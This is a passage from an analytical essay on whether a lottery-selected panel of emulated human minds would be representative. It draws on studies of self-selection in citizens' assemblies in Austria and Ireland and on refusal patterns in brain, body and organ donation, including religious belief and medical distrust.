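An organiser might not notice that this assumption had failed. The model estimates q from characteristics such as age, education and region, so it would give a firm refuser the same acceptance probability as a willing person who shared those characteristics. The refuser's share of the seats would then go to people who resembled them only in those characteristics.

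### Austria's Good Council

A panel that matched the public on age, education and income would also match its opinions if people who shared those traits thought alike. Researchers could test this with an assembly in Austria. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn, who campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, invited 10,000 randomly selected residents to join a council of 50 that would discuss inequality and give away €25 million of her inheritance.

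Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, reports that 14.2% of those invited registered, nearly three times the usual rate in Austria. Members received €1,200 for each of six weekends, whereas a government climate assembly had paid €100. The pay probably helped, and the worldwide news coverage may have too.

The pool was unbalanced despite the high acceptance rate. Graduates' share of the pool was 2.27 times their share of the population, while the ratio for people with only compulsory schooling was 0.38. For people who thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed, it was 0.55, and they were about half as likely to register as people who thought the distribution was unfair.

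The organisers corrected these imbalances with quotas on nine characteristics, including whether people thought the distribution was fair. They reserved 12 of the 50 seats for people who did, and had 191 such volunteers to choose from. The final council matched the population closely on all nine characteristics.

Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, compared around 200 volunteers who hadn't won a seat with a survey of about 1,000 residents. They adjusted for the traits used to select members, to see whether volunteers differed from similar people who hadn't volunteered. On scales from 0 to 1, volunteers scored 0.101 higher on support for a more equal distribution of wealth, 0.106 higher on support for taxing wealth and inheritances, and 0.107 higher on political activity such as signing petitions.

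On the tax scale, a person scores 1 for supporting both taxes, 0.5 for supporting one and 0 for supporting neither. A gap of 0.106 is therefore the difference that would result if about one person in ten switched from supporting neither tax to supporting both. Quotas for age, education and income can't close this gap, because it remains among people who are alike on all three.

The council's own discussions didn't cause the gap either. After the last weekend, members were no more likely than unsuccessful volunteers to support the two taxes in general, although the members had agreed on a design that would exempt the first €1 million. Both groups favoured the taxes more than the public did.

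The study probably overstates the problem for a typical assembly. A campaigner for wealth taxes issued the invitation, which may have put off people who disagreed with her. Of the unsuccessful volunteers, the comparison includes only those who agreed to take part in research, and they may have been especially keen on the topic. But the organiser of an emulated panel would probably be known for believing in emulation, so the first weakness makes the study more relevant to such a panel.

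### Ireland's abortion assembly

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the closest of these cases in subject, because it dealt with a moral question on which many people's views depend on their religion. Between November 2016 and April 2017, its 99 members spent five weekends discussing whether to keep a constitutional ban on abortion. A polling company recruited them door to door, with quotas for sex, age, social class and region but not for views on abortion.

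In *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020) surveyed the members but weren't allowed to ask about abortion until the third weekend. At that point, 62% disagreed with keeping the constitutional position as it was, 28% were neutral and 9% agreed. In a national poll at about the same time, 38% said they would vote to repeal the ban, 23% said they would vote to keep it, and the rest didn't know or wouldn't say. Among those who took a side, about 13% of members and 38% of the public wanted to keep the ban.

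The two surveys used different questions, and two weekends of discussion might already have changed some members' minds. But Farrell and colleagues also asked members during the first weekend whether the constitution should change in general, a question closely linked to views on abortion. Only 5% of members opposed change, compared with 22% of the public, so the imbalance seems to have existed from the start.

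Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives opted out. Recruiters told people that abortion was on the agenda at a time when newspapers were full of the campaign to repeal the ban, and opponents of repeal may have expected to be outnumbered. Recruiters also turned away anyone who had campaigned on either side or planned to, which removed the people most willing to defend an unpopular view.

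During the remaining weekends, most members who had been neutral or conservative became more liberal. By the end, 86% opposed keeping the ban as it was. Farrell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the evidence had persuaded these members or they had given in to the majority. If they had given in, discussion could increase a skew among the people who accept an invitation.

In a secret ballot, the members voted overwhelmingly to let parliament legislate for abortion, and 64% favoured abortion without restriction, according to a newspaper headline that Farrell and colleagues cite. Commentators were surprised at how liberal the proposals were. Yet in the 2018 referendum, voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%.

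The referendum is the best available answer to worries about unrepresentative assemblies, because two-thirds of voters endorsed the conclusion of an assembly with far too few conservatives. Farrell and colleagues add that members still heard the conservative case from expert witnesses, campaign groups and the few conservatives among them.

But an assembly can give the same yes-or-no answer as the public and still be heavily biased. Among people who had taken a side, support for change was about 25 points higher in the assembly than in the national poll. The gap didn't change which side won, because most of the public also wanted change. If only 45% of the public had wanted it, the same bias would have produced an assembly with 70% in favour, and the assembly would have disagreed with the public.

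Voters had heard what the assembly recommended, so the referendum wasn't an independent check either. The vote was also only on the constitution, so it doesn't show that a more balanced assembly would have gone as far as this one on the details of the law.

In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that came out of a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed the proposed wording. Spada and Peixoto quote a news report in which a government source said that faith in assemblies had suffered.

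Walsh argues in *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?* that Irish organisers should take account of people's attitudes as well as their age and class. Walsh's research with Johan Elkink found that well-educated and politically interested people are more likely to take part, but so are people who are unhappy with the political system or think it corrupt. Because dissatisfaction can draw people in as well as keep them away, the direction of a bias is hard to guess without measuring it.

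### Personality and religion

Accepters may also differ from refusers in ways that organisers would not think to check. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues studied locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. In 2023, Austria's statistics office invited 14,999 people to one-day assemblies on the lessons of the Covid-19 pandemic. On a five-point scale of belief in control over their own lives, those who took part averaged 3.95, compared with 3.50 in a survey of the public. The gap is more than half a standard deviation, which is large for a trait that no quota covered.

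The researchers had randomly varied the letters. The standard version asked for people's ideas and solutions, another asked about their experiences, and a third, called "Voice", stressed that the assembly wanted different perspectives, including those of people who are seldom heard. The Voice letter raised acceptance by about 17% relative to the standard one. The people it brought in also scored 0.13 to 0.18 points lower for control, which closed somewhat more than a quarter of the gap with the public.

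This is encouraging, because rewording a letter costs almost nothing. But the letter worked by making people feel they had something to contribute, so a similar one might help with people who would refuse a scan because they think their opinions don't matter, but not with those who think the scan would kill them.

None of these studies reports how religious the members were, or whether religious people were more likely to refuse. The organisers in Britain, Ireland and Austria set no quotas for religion. Farrell and colleagues mention churchgoing only among referendum voters, and say that those who seldom went to church were among the strongest supporters of repeal. The Irish assembly therefore probably had too few regular churchgoers, though nobody seems to have counted them.

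Religious people might be more willing than others to join an ordinary assembly, since regular churchgoers in many countries do more voluntary work. But as with phone polls, their willingness to take part would be a poor guide to whether they would agree to a brain scan.

### How the public judges a skewed panel

An unrepresentative panel may reach good conclusions and still fail to persuade the public. Germann tested this in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* with 1,308 Irish adults in late 2022. Participants read about a hypothetical decision on whether to pay everyone a basic income. The decision always went against the participant's view, because people rarely object to a procedure when they like the result.

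Readers rated the process about 0.6 standard deviations fairer when a representative assembly had advised parliament than when parliament had decided alone. Roughly half of this gain disappeared if the assembly had 5 percentage points too many members who disagreed with the reader, and all of it disappeared at 20 points. Having too many graduates also reduced the gain, but even a 20-point excess didn't eliminate it. People seem to mind an excess of members who disagree with them more than an excess of graduates.

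In the invented population, C's share fell by 19 points between the population and the pool, which is close to the larger bias in Germann's experiment. But the experiment told readers exactly how skewed the assembly was, and most real assemblies don't get this kind of scrutiny. Germann notes that the Irish media have paid little attention to the biases in Ireland's assemblies. A panel that claimed to settle humanity's values would probably be examined more closely.

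Strict proportionality may not be the only way to earn trust. Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies when those most affected*, a press release about a 2026 survey of around 3,000 people in the UK, reports more trust in climate assemblies that give a bigger say to the people most affected by climate change or climate policy. The public might likewise accept extra seats for groups with a lot to lose from the panel's decisions, but these seats would help only groups whose members are willing to serve.

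### Quotas on attitudes

Germann recommends that organisers always set quotas for people's views on the policy under discussion, which few currently do. The British and Austrian cases show that this is practical and helps somewhat. If the Irish assembly had reserved seats for opponents of abortion, it would probably have started with two or three times as many of them. An emulated panel could have quotas for beliefs about the soul, personal identity or the moral status of software, if someone first surveyed the population to find out how common each belief was.

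A panel can't have many such quotas. Spada and Peixoto calculate that if organisers divide people by gender and into five equal groups each by age, income, education and region, a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from every combination. If one of those characteristics includes a minority of one in ten, the number doubles to 2,500. The median assembly in the OECD data has 40 members, and an emulated panel might not have many more, given the likely cost of each scan. In practice organisers set quotas for each characteristic separately, so a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of Muslims but no Muslim women.

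Somebody also has to choose which attitudes to set quotas for, and a single question may not capture the opinion that matters. The Good Council had the right number of members who thought wealth was fairly distributed, but its members still supported wealth taxes more than similar people outside it. A quota for people who believe in a soul could fail in the same way, as a quota for a religious label can.

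Unlike age or region, attitudes are also easy to fake. Spada and Peixoto warn that people who know the selection criteria can exploit them, because people with rare combinations of traits are more likely to get a seat. At Climate Assembly UK, three of the four volunteers who weren't at all concerned about the climate got seats, compared with about 6% of volunteers overall. Someone who badly wanted to be uploaded would have a strong incentive to claim a rare objection to uploading, and the organisers would have no record to check it against.

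## Who refuses to give a brain or a body to science

People have donated their brains to research for decades, and this is the closest existing practice to a scan after natural death. In both cases a person agrees while alive, and a team removes the brain soon after death and cuts it up. Brain donation is a poor guide to whether people would agree to be scanned while alive, because a donor gives up nothing they still need. Even for a scan after death, it probably overstates people's willingness, because brain banks ask for help against diseases that often run in the donor's own family, and nobody expects the donated tissue to become conscious and take part in a debate.

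### How many people agree

Toro, Eromosele and colleagues (2025), in *Organ Donation for Research Biobanking Among Historically Marginalized Racial and Ethnic Groups*, reviewed 18 studies with 12,124 participants. Sixteen of the studies dealt with brain donation, and nearly all took place in the United States. The table gives some of the consent rates they collected. (A consent rate is the share of people asked, or of families asked, who agree to a donation.)

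| Who was asked | What they were asked | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Older Americans | to join a brain donation programme | 49% of Black people, 75% of White people |
| Relatives of Americans who had just died | to give the dead person's brain | 57% of Black families, 74% of White families |
| Volunteers at an American Alzheimer's centre | to leave their brain | 51% of Hispanic people, 59% overall |
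| Older Black Americans in a study of ageing | to leave their brain | 46% |
| Adults in Ghana and Nigeria | whether they would leave their brain | 19% |

The American rates are far higher than the 4% typical of citizens' assemblies, but most of these people had already volunteered for medical research. The people most likely to refuse had mostly turned down that earlier invitation, so the rates don't include them.

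The relatives, by contrast, hadn't volunteered for anything. In *African-American and Caucasian participation in postmortem human brain donation for neuropsychiatric research* (Deep-Soboslay, Mighdoll and colleagues, 2019), a neurologist or psychiatrist telephoned families on the morning of an autopsy and asked for the brain. They reached 1,213 families, and 70% agreed. That is a high rate for an unsolicited call to someone who has just lost a spouse or a child. But a medical examiner was going to open the body anyway, so the families were deciding only whether to donate the brain. Any relatives who strongly opposed the autopsy had already failed to prevent it.

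The survey in Ghana and Nigeria comes closest to sampling the general public. Singh, Arulogun and colleagues (2022), in *Biological sample donation and informed consent for neurobiobanking*, questioned 1,015 people in seven towns and cities. These people were probably more willing to donate samples than the two countries' populations as a whole, because they were drawn from people who had attended stroke-prevention events, and half had been to university or college.

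Many people who don't agree to donate haven't refused either. Powell, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding brain donation decisions*, followed 277 people at an Alzheimer's research centre in Cleveland. At their first visit, 41% signed up to donate their brains, 9% declined, and 50% were undecided. Without an "undecided" option on the form, 59% would have appeared to refuse. Black participants were about half as likely as White ones to sign up (24% against 45%), but 61% of them were undecided and only 15% said no.

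This makes the rates in the table hard to apply to the organisers' lottery, because an undecided person who never answers a letter counts as a refusal. But it is mildly good news for them, since it suggests that conditional refusers greatly outnumber firm ones, at least among people who like research enough to visit a laboratory every year.

### Burying the body whole

Researchers usually attribute refusal to people's beliefs, distrust or lack of information. These reasons are easy to confuse, and they have very different consequences for a panel. People who would have agreed with better information may hold much the same values as those who did agree, but when people refuse because of a belief about the soul, the panel underrepresents that belief.

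For *Will My Soul Go to Heaven If They Take My Brain?* (2017), Boise, Hinton and colleagues held 18 focus groups at four American Alzheimer's centres, with 61 research volunteers and 34 of their relatives. The participants were African American, Chinese, Latino and White. Their worries were about how researchers remove and use the brain, what their religion allowed, and what their families would think. The researchers found many of the same worries in all four ethnic groups. Focus groups can't show how common a worry is, but this result suggests that fear for the soul isn't peculiar to one culture.

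The same group then surveyed volunteers at 15 centres for *Willingness to Be a Brain Donor* (2017). Volunteers were less willing to donate if they believed that the body should remain whole at burial or feared that researchers might treat it disrespectfully. Of all the findings on brain donation, the one about wholeness is the most useful to the organisers, because it links refusal to a specific belief that they can ask about in a questionnaire. These volunteers were already helping Alzheimer's researchers, and the belief is presumably more common among people who aren't.

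The belief seems to be very common in Ghana and Nigeria. Singh and colleagues asked the 824 people who wouldn't donate their brains for their reasons, and let them give more than one.

| Reason for refusing | Share of refusers |
|---|---|
| Want to go back to God complete | 47% |
| Don't know enough about it | 33% |
| Don't trust medical systems | 28% |
| Against my religion | 15% |
| People will think I'm involved in the occult | 11% |
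| Just don't want to | 6% |

Three times as many people said they wanted to return to God complete as said donation was against their religion. Almost everyone in the survey was Christian or Muslim, and few theologians in either religion think God needs an intact body to raise the dead. So people can refuse out of religious conviction even if they don't believe their religion forbids donation and few of its scholars support their view. An organiser who predicted refusals from official doctrine would badly underestimate them in these two countries. Approval from a bishop or an imam might also persuade fewer people than the organisers hoped, since many of these refusers never thought their religion forbade donation.

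Reserving the right number of seats for each religion wouldn't help either, because the organisers could still fill them all with people from the willing fifth. After the researchers adjusted for education and other characteristics, Muslims and Christians didn't differ detectably in their willingness to donate.

In the United States, it's hard to separate the effect of religious belief on brain donation from that of race, because Black Americans are on average more religious than White Americans and also have more reason to distrust doctors. A study of 233 older people in Toro and colleagues' review helps to do so. Among its White participants, those with more intrinsic religiousness, meaning that they valued their faith for its own sake rather than for company or standing, were less likely to be brain donors. A history of abuse of Black patients can't explain this difference. The study is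 small, and devout people may differ from others in unmeasured ways, but it is fairly good evidence that belief itself affects donation.

Singh and colleagues also asked questions that, between them, come close to comparing destructive scanning with a harmless scan. About 37% of their respondents would let researchers share their brain tissue with other scientists, while 55% would let them share images of their brain. At least 18 people in every 100 therefore objected to sharing the tissue but not the pictures. Those people resemble conditional refusers who would accept a scan if it left the brain alone. But 45% wouldn't share even the images, which cost them nothing physically. (The figures are a little odd, as nearly twice as many people would share brain tissue as would donate a brain. Some probably took the question to mean tissue that researchers already had.)

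### Distrust and its history

The best-known reason for Black Americans to distrust medical researchers is the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and didn't treat them even after penicillin became the standard cure. The researchers also offered to pay for the men's burials if their families allowed an autopsy, and most of the families were too poor to turn the money down easily.

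The use of dead Black people's bodies goes back much further. In 1852 the Medical College of Georgia bought an enslaved man, Grandison Harris, whose work included digging up fresh corpses from a Black cemetery for students to dissect. In 1989 builders found thousands of human bones in the college's old basement, most of them from Black people. More recently, in 2023, American prosecutors charged the manager of Harvard Medical School's morgue with stealing and selling parts of donated bodies, including brains, and he later pleaded guilty.

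*Attitudes About Brain Donation Among African American Research Participants* (Dyslin, Dunlop and colleagues, 2020) reports on seven focus groups. Participants talked about racism, both as history and as something people still faced in health care, and about being treated as objects. In another study in Toro and colleagues' review, some Black participants worried that signing a legal agreement to give their brain might limit their choices about medical care at the end of life, or hand those choices to staff they didn't trust. This fear would be much more reasonable if the organisers of an emulated panel were asking, because they could use a brain only if they reached it within minutes of death. They might also be waiting for it before the panel could start, and they would have strong views about where and how the volunteer died.

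Mistrust of the medical system may not be the leading reason people are unwilling to donate, though Toro and colleagues say it is. It came third in Singh and colleagues' survey. Caban-Holt, Cuccaro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 227 African Americans and found that only 27% would donate their brains, but that mistrust wasn't a significant barrier to taking part in research. Many of those surveyed trusted researchers, apparently because of years of outreach in their communities. Trust may therefore be necessary for many people but far from sufficient.

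Distrust alone doesn't explain how bereaved families responded to the telephone calls either. Black families whose cases went through the medical examiner's office in Baltimore agreed 60.5% of the time, more often than Black families at the offices in Washington and northern Virginia, though the Virginia figure comes from only 14 families. An explanation based on memories of abuse would have led us to expect the Baltimore families to be especially reluctant, because doctors at the city's Johns Hopkins Hospital took cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman, in 1951 and turned them into a famous cell line without asking her.

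Relatives of organ donors provide a cleaner test. Toro and colleagues cite a study of 690 deceased organ donors at one American organisation, in which families refused permission for research in 9% of cases when the donor was White, 16% when the donor was Black and 24% when the donor belonged to another racial minority. Surgeons had removed organs from all these donors or were about to, so a wish to bury the body whole can't account for much of the difference. Something about research itself seems to put these families off, and distrust of researchers is the obvious candidate. Such distrust would also matter for a harmless scan, even though the scan would leave the body whole.

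People in majority groups also have doubts. *Attitude and concerns of healthy individuals regarding post-mortem brain donation* (2023) reports on focus groups with 103 people in Milan, Turin, Rome and Naples. Participants expressed a lot of uncertainty about whether doctors can reliably tell that a brain has died, and their attitudes to donation depended partly on their trust in research and medical institutions.

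Religious belief and distrust of researchers can also reinforce each other. In Britain in 1987, pathologists kept the brain of Cyril Isaacs, an Orthodox Jew, for research without telling his family, who would have objected on religious grounds. His widow found out by chance more than a decade later, and an official investigation then found that pathologists had kept thousands of other brains without telling the families. A relative in her position might refuse any later request for a brain because of her faith, or because of how researchers had treated that faith. A survey that let her give only one reason would get a misleading answer.

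### What information can change

Few people have ever thought about giving their brain to science. Only 10% of Singh and colleagues' respondents had heard of brain donation for research. Morlett Paredes, Guareña and colleagues (2023), in *To donate, or not to donate, that is the question*, interviewed 40 Latinos in the United States, most of them born in Mexico, and found that 92% were unfamiliar with the idea. Some assumed that they had already agreed to it, because they were registered organ donors on their driving licence. (The brain isn't included.)

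The interviewers explained what brain donation involves and how it helps dementia research, and by the end almost all 40 participants supported it. Their support is weak evidence that ignorance was the only obstacle, because they had spent an hour on the phone with a friendly researcher who obviously favored donation, and supporting it committed them to nothing. About 65% said that religion, culture or family tradition would be a barrier for other Latinos but not for themselves. Some of them may have been politely describing their own doubts. They may also have been right about other people, since they were mostly recruited through social media and personal contacts and were younger than participants in earlier studies.

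Two small American studies tested a single information session and got different results. In 2013 Jefferson, Lambe and colleagues gave one to 52 older African Americans from a research registry and 11 of their relatives. Average scores for knowledge, attitudes and trust didn't change significantly. Afterwards 69% of participants discussed the session with people close to them, but only 10% were interested in changing their donation status. *Brief Brain Tissue Donation Community Presentations Increase Knowledge* describes a slide presentation to 21 Black Americans in late 2024. The share who said they knew very little about brain donation fell from 90% to 5%, and participants became more willing to donate. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, because the study was small, had no comparison group and used a questionnaire given straight after the talk. The 2013 study was larger and found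 no significant gain in knowledge, though its participants may have had less to learn because most were already on a research registry.

Longer contact seems to work better. The Minority Aging Research Study, which follows older Black Americans, held group sessions, then met each participant individually, and then spoke with the family in person or by conference call. Of 755 participants, 46% agreed to donate their brains. That rate is no higher than in some studies that did much less, so it doesn't prove much on its own. Deep-Soboslay and colleagues describe a better comparison from a study of strokes and dementia, in which a special recruitment programme for African Americans raised the share of completed autopsies from 2% to 29%.

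In Cleveland, staff raised the subject again at every annual visit. Of the 139 people who were undecided at first, 32 later signed up, 17 declined and 90 were still undecided at their latest visit. Time and repeated conversation therefore led to about two acceptances for every refusal. Only three of those who signed up at the start later changed their answer.

It also mattered who asked. Powell and colleagues found that one staff member at one of the two Cleveland sites, nicknamed the "super-consenter", had more than twice the odds of signing people up at the first visit as the rest of the staff combined. The researchers didn't record what this person did differently, and the staff may have met different kinds of participants. Still, an organiser who sent an excellent recruiter to Lagos and a mediocre one to Lima could easily create a difference in sign-up rates between the two cities and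 mistake it for a difference in worldview.

Learning what donation involves can make people more willing or less willing. Some religious participants in Toro and colleagues' review became open to donation when they heard that it would barely affect the burial or how the body looked, so their objection had rested partly on a factual mistake. An honest account of destructive scanning would reassure them about the face and the funeral, but would also have to say that technicians will cut the brain into millions of slices and that the emulation may believe it is the donor. Those details might well turn mild doubts into serious ones.

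Eunice Rivers, a Black nurse who had driven the men in the Tuskegee study to their appointments and visited them at home for years, asked their families for permission to perform autopsies. Nearly every family said yes. Rivers did what advocates of sustained contact now recommend, but for a study that betrayed the people who trusted her. A high acceptance rate after years of contact may mean that people understood the project and approved of it, or only that they trusted the person asking. The organisers would need to check which, for instance by having someone independent ask volunteers what they thought they had agreed to.

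### Leaving the whole body

People who leave their bodies to medical schools know that students will dissect them, so body donation is an even more direct test of the wish to keep one's body whole. It is less relevant to fears about the mind, because the students don't study the donor's memories.

In *Body donation under Italy's recent legal reforms*, Puci, Sotgiu and colleagues (2025) surveyed students and staff at the University of Sassari's medical school and found that 81.6% of nonbelievers would donate their bodies, compared with 65.2% of believers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for whether people knew an organ donor and how appropriate they thought body donation was. Only 19% of those invited answered, and nearly all the respondents were in medicine or related professions. Three-quarters of the believers didn't practise their religion, so the gap might well be wider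 among regular Massgoers.

Of the 118 people in this survey who refused, 58 gave anxiety as their reason, 28 gave their family's opinion, and only two gave conflict with their religion. Yet 81 of the 233 believers refused, compared with the roughly 43 who would have done so at the nonbelievers' rate. Religion, or something that goes with it, was therefore associated with nearly 40 extra refusals. The questionnaire allowed only one answer, and someone who feels uneasy about dissection because of how they were brought up might sincerely call it anxiety.

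In the German interviews, people who had declined an assembly raised hardly any moral objections. Organisers who interviewed people after they declined a brain scan might hear equally few, but judging by the Italian figures, this would be weak evidence that moral objections were rare. The organisers would do better to ask everybody about their beliefs before offering the scan, and then compare acceptance rates between people with different beliefs.

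The gap between Italian believers and nonbelievers is nearly the same size as the one in Laakasuo and colleagues' studies of mind uploading. If willingness follows a bell curve, believers are about half a standard deviation below nonbelievers, compared with a little under half for approval of uploading. If 1% of nonbelievers accepted a request, about 0.23% of believers would, so nonbelievers would be more than four times as likely to end up in the pool. Nobody knows whether a bell curve describes such extreme cases well. But it's reassuring about the method that an Italian survey about dissection and an English-language one about a science fiction story lead to similar estimates, though both suggest that the panel would underrepresent believers.

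Religion can also make people more willing to donate their bodies. Tzu Chi, a Buddhist charity in Taiwan founded by the nun Cheng Yen, has encouraged its followers to leave their bodies to its medical school since the 1990s, and tens of thousands have registered. Cheng Yen gives them a religious reason to donate, teaching that people have the use of their bodies but don't own them. The school calls the donors "silent mentors". Its students meet the donors' families before the dissection, which ends with a funeral ceremony.

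The organisers could hope for something similar, but they couldn't wait hours for a brain, as a medical school can for a body. Buddhists who leave the dead undisturbed for eight hours could become silent mentors, depending on the school's rules, but would have to refuse a scan. The Tzu Chi donors also give their bodies to train doctors, which is easily seen as compassionate. Joining an emulated panel would look to many people more like a bid for influence.

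### From willingness to donation

Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to donating. In Sassari, 73% of respondents were willing to donate their bodies, but Puci and colleagues report that Italy is still short of donated bodies and that only 32% of those surveyed had heard of the law under which they would donate. In the United States, perhaps 20,000 people a year leave their bodies to science, out of about three million who die. Many of the rest would probably have told a pollster that donation was a good idea.

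People who sign up for brain donation usually follow through more reliably, because a research team already knows them. Of the 21 Cleveland participants who died during the study, 16 had a brain autopsy. In a larger study of African Americans that Deep-Soboslay and colleagues describe, 352 of 784 participants agreed to donate, but researchers had completed autopsies on only 2.9% of those enrolled when they published, presumably because most participants were still alive. The organisers of a scan after natural death could likewise start with a perfectly balanced list of volunteers and need 40 years to find out who on it would reach the panel.

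Those losses wouldn't be random either. In the Minority Aging Research Study, families were the most common cause of delay after a death. Some relatives had never heard about the promise to donate, and others held up the procedure until they had more information or religious permission. A brain bank can often cope with a delay of several hours, but the same delay could make a brain useless for scanning. Volunteers from devout families who had accepted the invitation would therefore be more likely to go unscanned.

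Indecision can have the same effect. *Consent for Brain Tissue Donation after Intracerebral Haemorrhage* (2015) recorded why 94 people who had suffered a brain haemorrhage, or their relatives, declined to donate. The most common reason was that the relative felt unable to decide. Of the 91 who consented, ten explained that they saw the body as merely a physical shell. Over-representing people with this view of what a person is would be a serious problem for a panel that had to decide what humanity should think about minds and bodies, though it would not matter to a brain bank.

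White people are heavily overrepresented in collections of donated brains. According to Morlett Paredes and colleagues, they account for 91% of the autopsy data at American Alzheimer's centres, while Latinos, who made up 18.5% of the population, account for 3.7%. African Americans provide about 2% of the brain donations to the country's national Alzheimer's data centre, according to *Attitudes, Beliefs and Knowledge About Brain Donation Among Black Americans* (Caban-Holt, Cuccaro and colleagues, 2025).

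Refusal can't explain most of the shortage of Latino donors. Latinos' share of the autopsy data is only a fifth of their share of the population, and still less than half after allowing for their younger average age. But when researchers asked volunteers at an Alzheimer's centre to donate, 51% of Hispanic participants agreed, compared with 59% overall. In Boise's survey, Latinos were more willing than others. Most of the missing Latino donors were probably never asked, because they weren't patients at the right hospital, hadn't joined a study, or couldn't find anyone there who spoke Spanish. *Addressing Health Disparities in ADRC Brain Donation* describes how Columbia University's centre in New York now employs bilingual staff and makes brain donation a planned topic at participants' visits.

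A lottery would handle this part of the problem better than any brain bank has, because it would invite everyone on the list, including people who had never met a researcher. The remaining imbalance would come from refusal. Compared with the imbalance in today's collections, it would probably be smaller by race but larger by belief.

Nobody can check the second half of that prediction against records of who donates. *The Demographics of Whole-Body Donors in Wisconsin* (Traynor, Egede and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had left their bodies to Wisconsin's medical schools with the state's population. The donors' median age at death was 86, most were White and had no college degree, and 28% had served in the armed forces. The researchers could identify an excess of veterans because official statistics count them, but the American census doesn't collect data on religion or belief in bodily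 resurrection.

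## What organ donation shows about faith, trust and family

Organ donation has better records than brain or body donation. British hospitals record the families they ask, so the figures include people who would never have joined a research study. But organ donation is much easier to agree to than a brain scan, because it saves someone on a waiting list, takes place after death and leaves no copy of the donor's mind. Consent rates for transplantation therefore can't predict how many people would accept a scan. They are more useful for finding out which kinds of refusal become less common when the religious advice, the law or the way of asking changes.

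### Why British families refuse

In 2025/26, 57% of UK families asked about organ donation agreed to it, down from 69% five years earlier, according to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), the public body that runs the donation service. Independent Living's *Organ donation* (2026) reports that in September the service began treating donation as urgent for the first time.

The latest figures by ethnicity are for the year to March 2025 and come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Ethnicity Differences in Organ Donation and Transplantation*. The reasons in the table cover all refusals over five years.

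| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rate, 2020/21 | 74.7% | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| Consent rate, 2024/25 | 63.0% | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Share of refusals, by main reason* | | | |
| Against religious or cultural beliefs | 1.3% | 29.6% | 20.5% |
| Patient had said they didn't want to donate | 26.4% | 19.1% | 24.5% |
| Process would take too long | 15.9% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Family unsure what the patient wanted | 12.7% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
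| Family didn't want surgery to the body | 9.0% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Body should be buried whole (not for religious reasons) | 2.4% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Over the five years, about one in five Asian families who were asked refused mainly for religious or cultural reasons, compared with one in seven Black families and one in 240 white families. If everyone who refused for these reasons had agreed, the consent rate would have been 53% instead of 33% for Asian families and 44% instead of 30% for Black families, while the white rate would have stayed at about 67%. These objections account for more than half of the gap between Asian and white families, but well under half of the gap between Black and white families.

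Distrust barely appears in the records. Of more than 5,000 refusals, staff attributed only four to a suspicion that doctors had limited the patient's treatment to get the organs. But a specialist nurse from the donation service chooses the reason from a list after talking to the family, and few relatives would tell that nurse they suspected the hospital. Nurses recorded a "strong refusal", one they thought it wrong to probe, about twice as often for Black families as for white ones, and distrust may be behind some of those refusals.

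American figures are older and show a smaller gap. In a national study published in 2013, David Goldberg and colleagues found that about 77% of white families agreed to donation, compared with about 68% of Hispanic, 55% of Black and 48% of Asian families. Black families in the United States were therefore about 70% as likely as white families to agree, while in Britain they are now just under half as likely. The two countries count consent differently, but a gap that varies this much probably depends on local conditions as well as on beliefs.

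Ethnicity is also a crude guide to religion. People of Indian origin make up 3.1% of the population of England and Wales, and in 2024/25 they made up 3.2% of those who registered as donors and 3.7% of those who registered a refusal. For people of Pakistani origin, who make up 2.7% of the population, the figures were 0.6% and 7.1%. Most British Pakistanis are Muslim and most British Indians are Hindu or Sikh, so the single figure for Asian families probably hides a large difference between religions. (The service knows the ethnicity of only 14% of new donors, so the comparison is rough.)

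Most of the recent fall in consent came from white families, whose rate dropped by almost 12 points while the Asian and Black rates hardly changed. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026), in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, point to declining trust in the health service. In 2020, 70% of people polled rated it as good, but since October 2022 more than 60% have consistently rated it as bad. Family consent fell over the same period, and its correlation of 0.73 with trust is weak evidence of a cause, because many things got worse after the pandemic. Still, white families seem to have responded to something that had little effect on other families, although the numbers of Asian and Black families are small enough to hide a modest change.

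As a result, Asian families' relative acceptance rose from 0.42 to 0.52, even though they were hardly more willing than before.

### Believers who refuse what their religion permits

Most major religious authorities permit organ donation, and some encourage it. The Catholic catechism calls donation after death noble and meritorious. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from across the Muslim world, permitted it with conditions in 1988. Many rabbis who forbid giving a body to research allow a transplant because it saves a particular patient. Few Hindu or Buddhist teachers object to donation.

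Yet many believers refuse, partly because religious scholars disagree more than a list of official positions suggests. Muhammad Shafi, a former Grand Mufti of Pakistan, held that transplanting human organs was forbidden, and many British mosques belong to the same Deobandi tradition. Some members of the public interviewed in England for *Subgroup differences in public attitudes, preferences and self-reported behaviour* (Boadu, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) complained that community leaders couldn't agree.

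Believers may also be unaware of the permissive rulings. Alshamsi, Al-Bluwi and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward organ donation among university students in the United Arab Emirates*, found that only 23% of 521 students believed that Islam permits donation. But 69% were willing to donate after death, so at least 45% were willing without believing that Islam permits it, which suggests that many people don't base their decision on what scholars allow.

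The students' other answers suggest that three things matter more. The odds of being willing to donate (the chance that a student was willing divided by the chance that they weren't) were 92% lower among students who wanted their whole body buried, 80% lower among those who thought their religion didn't accept donation, and 67% lower among those who thought their family didn't accept it. As in Ghana and Nigeria, the wish for a whole body predicted refusal better than a belief about what religion forbids. The figures probably exaggerate all three effects, because the questionnaire listed these as reasons for not donating, and students who had already decided to refuse were more likely to tick one.

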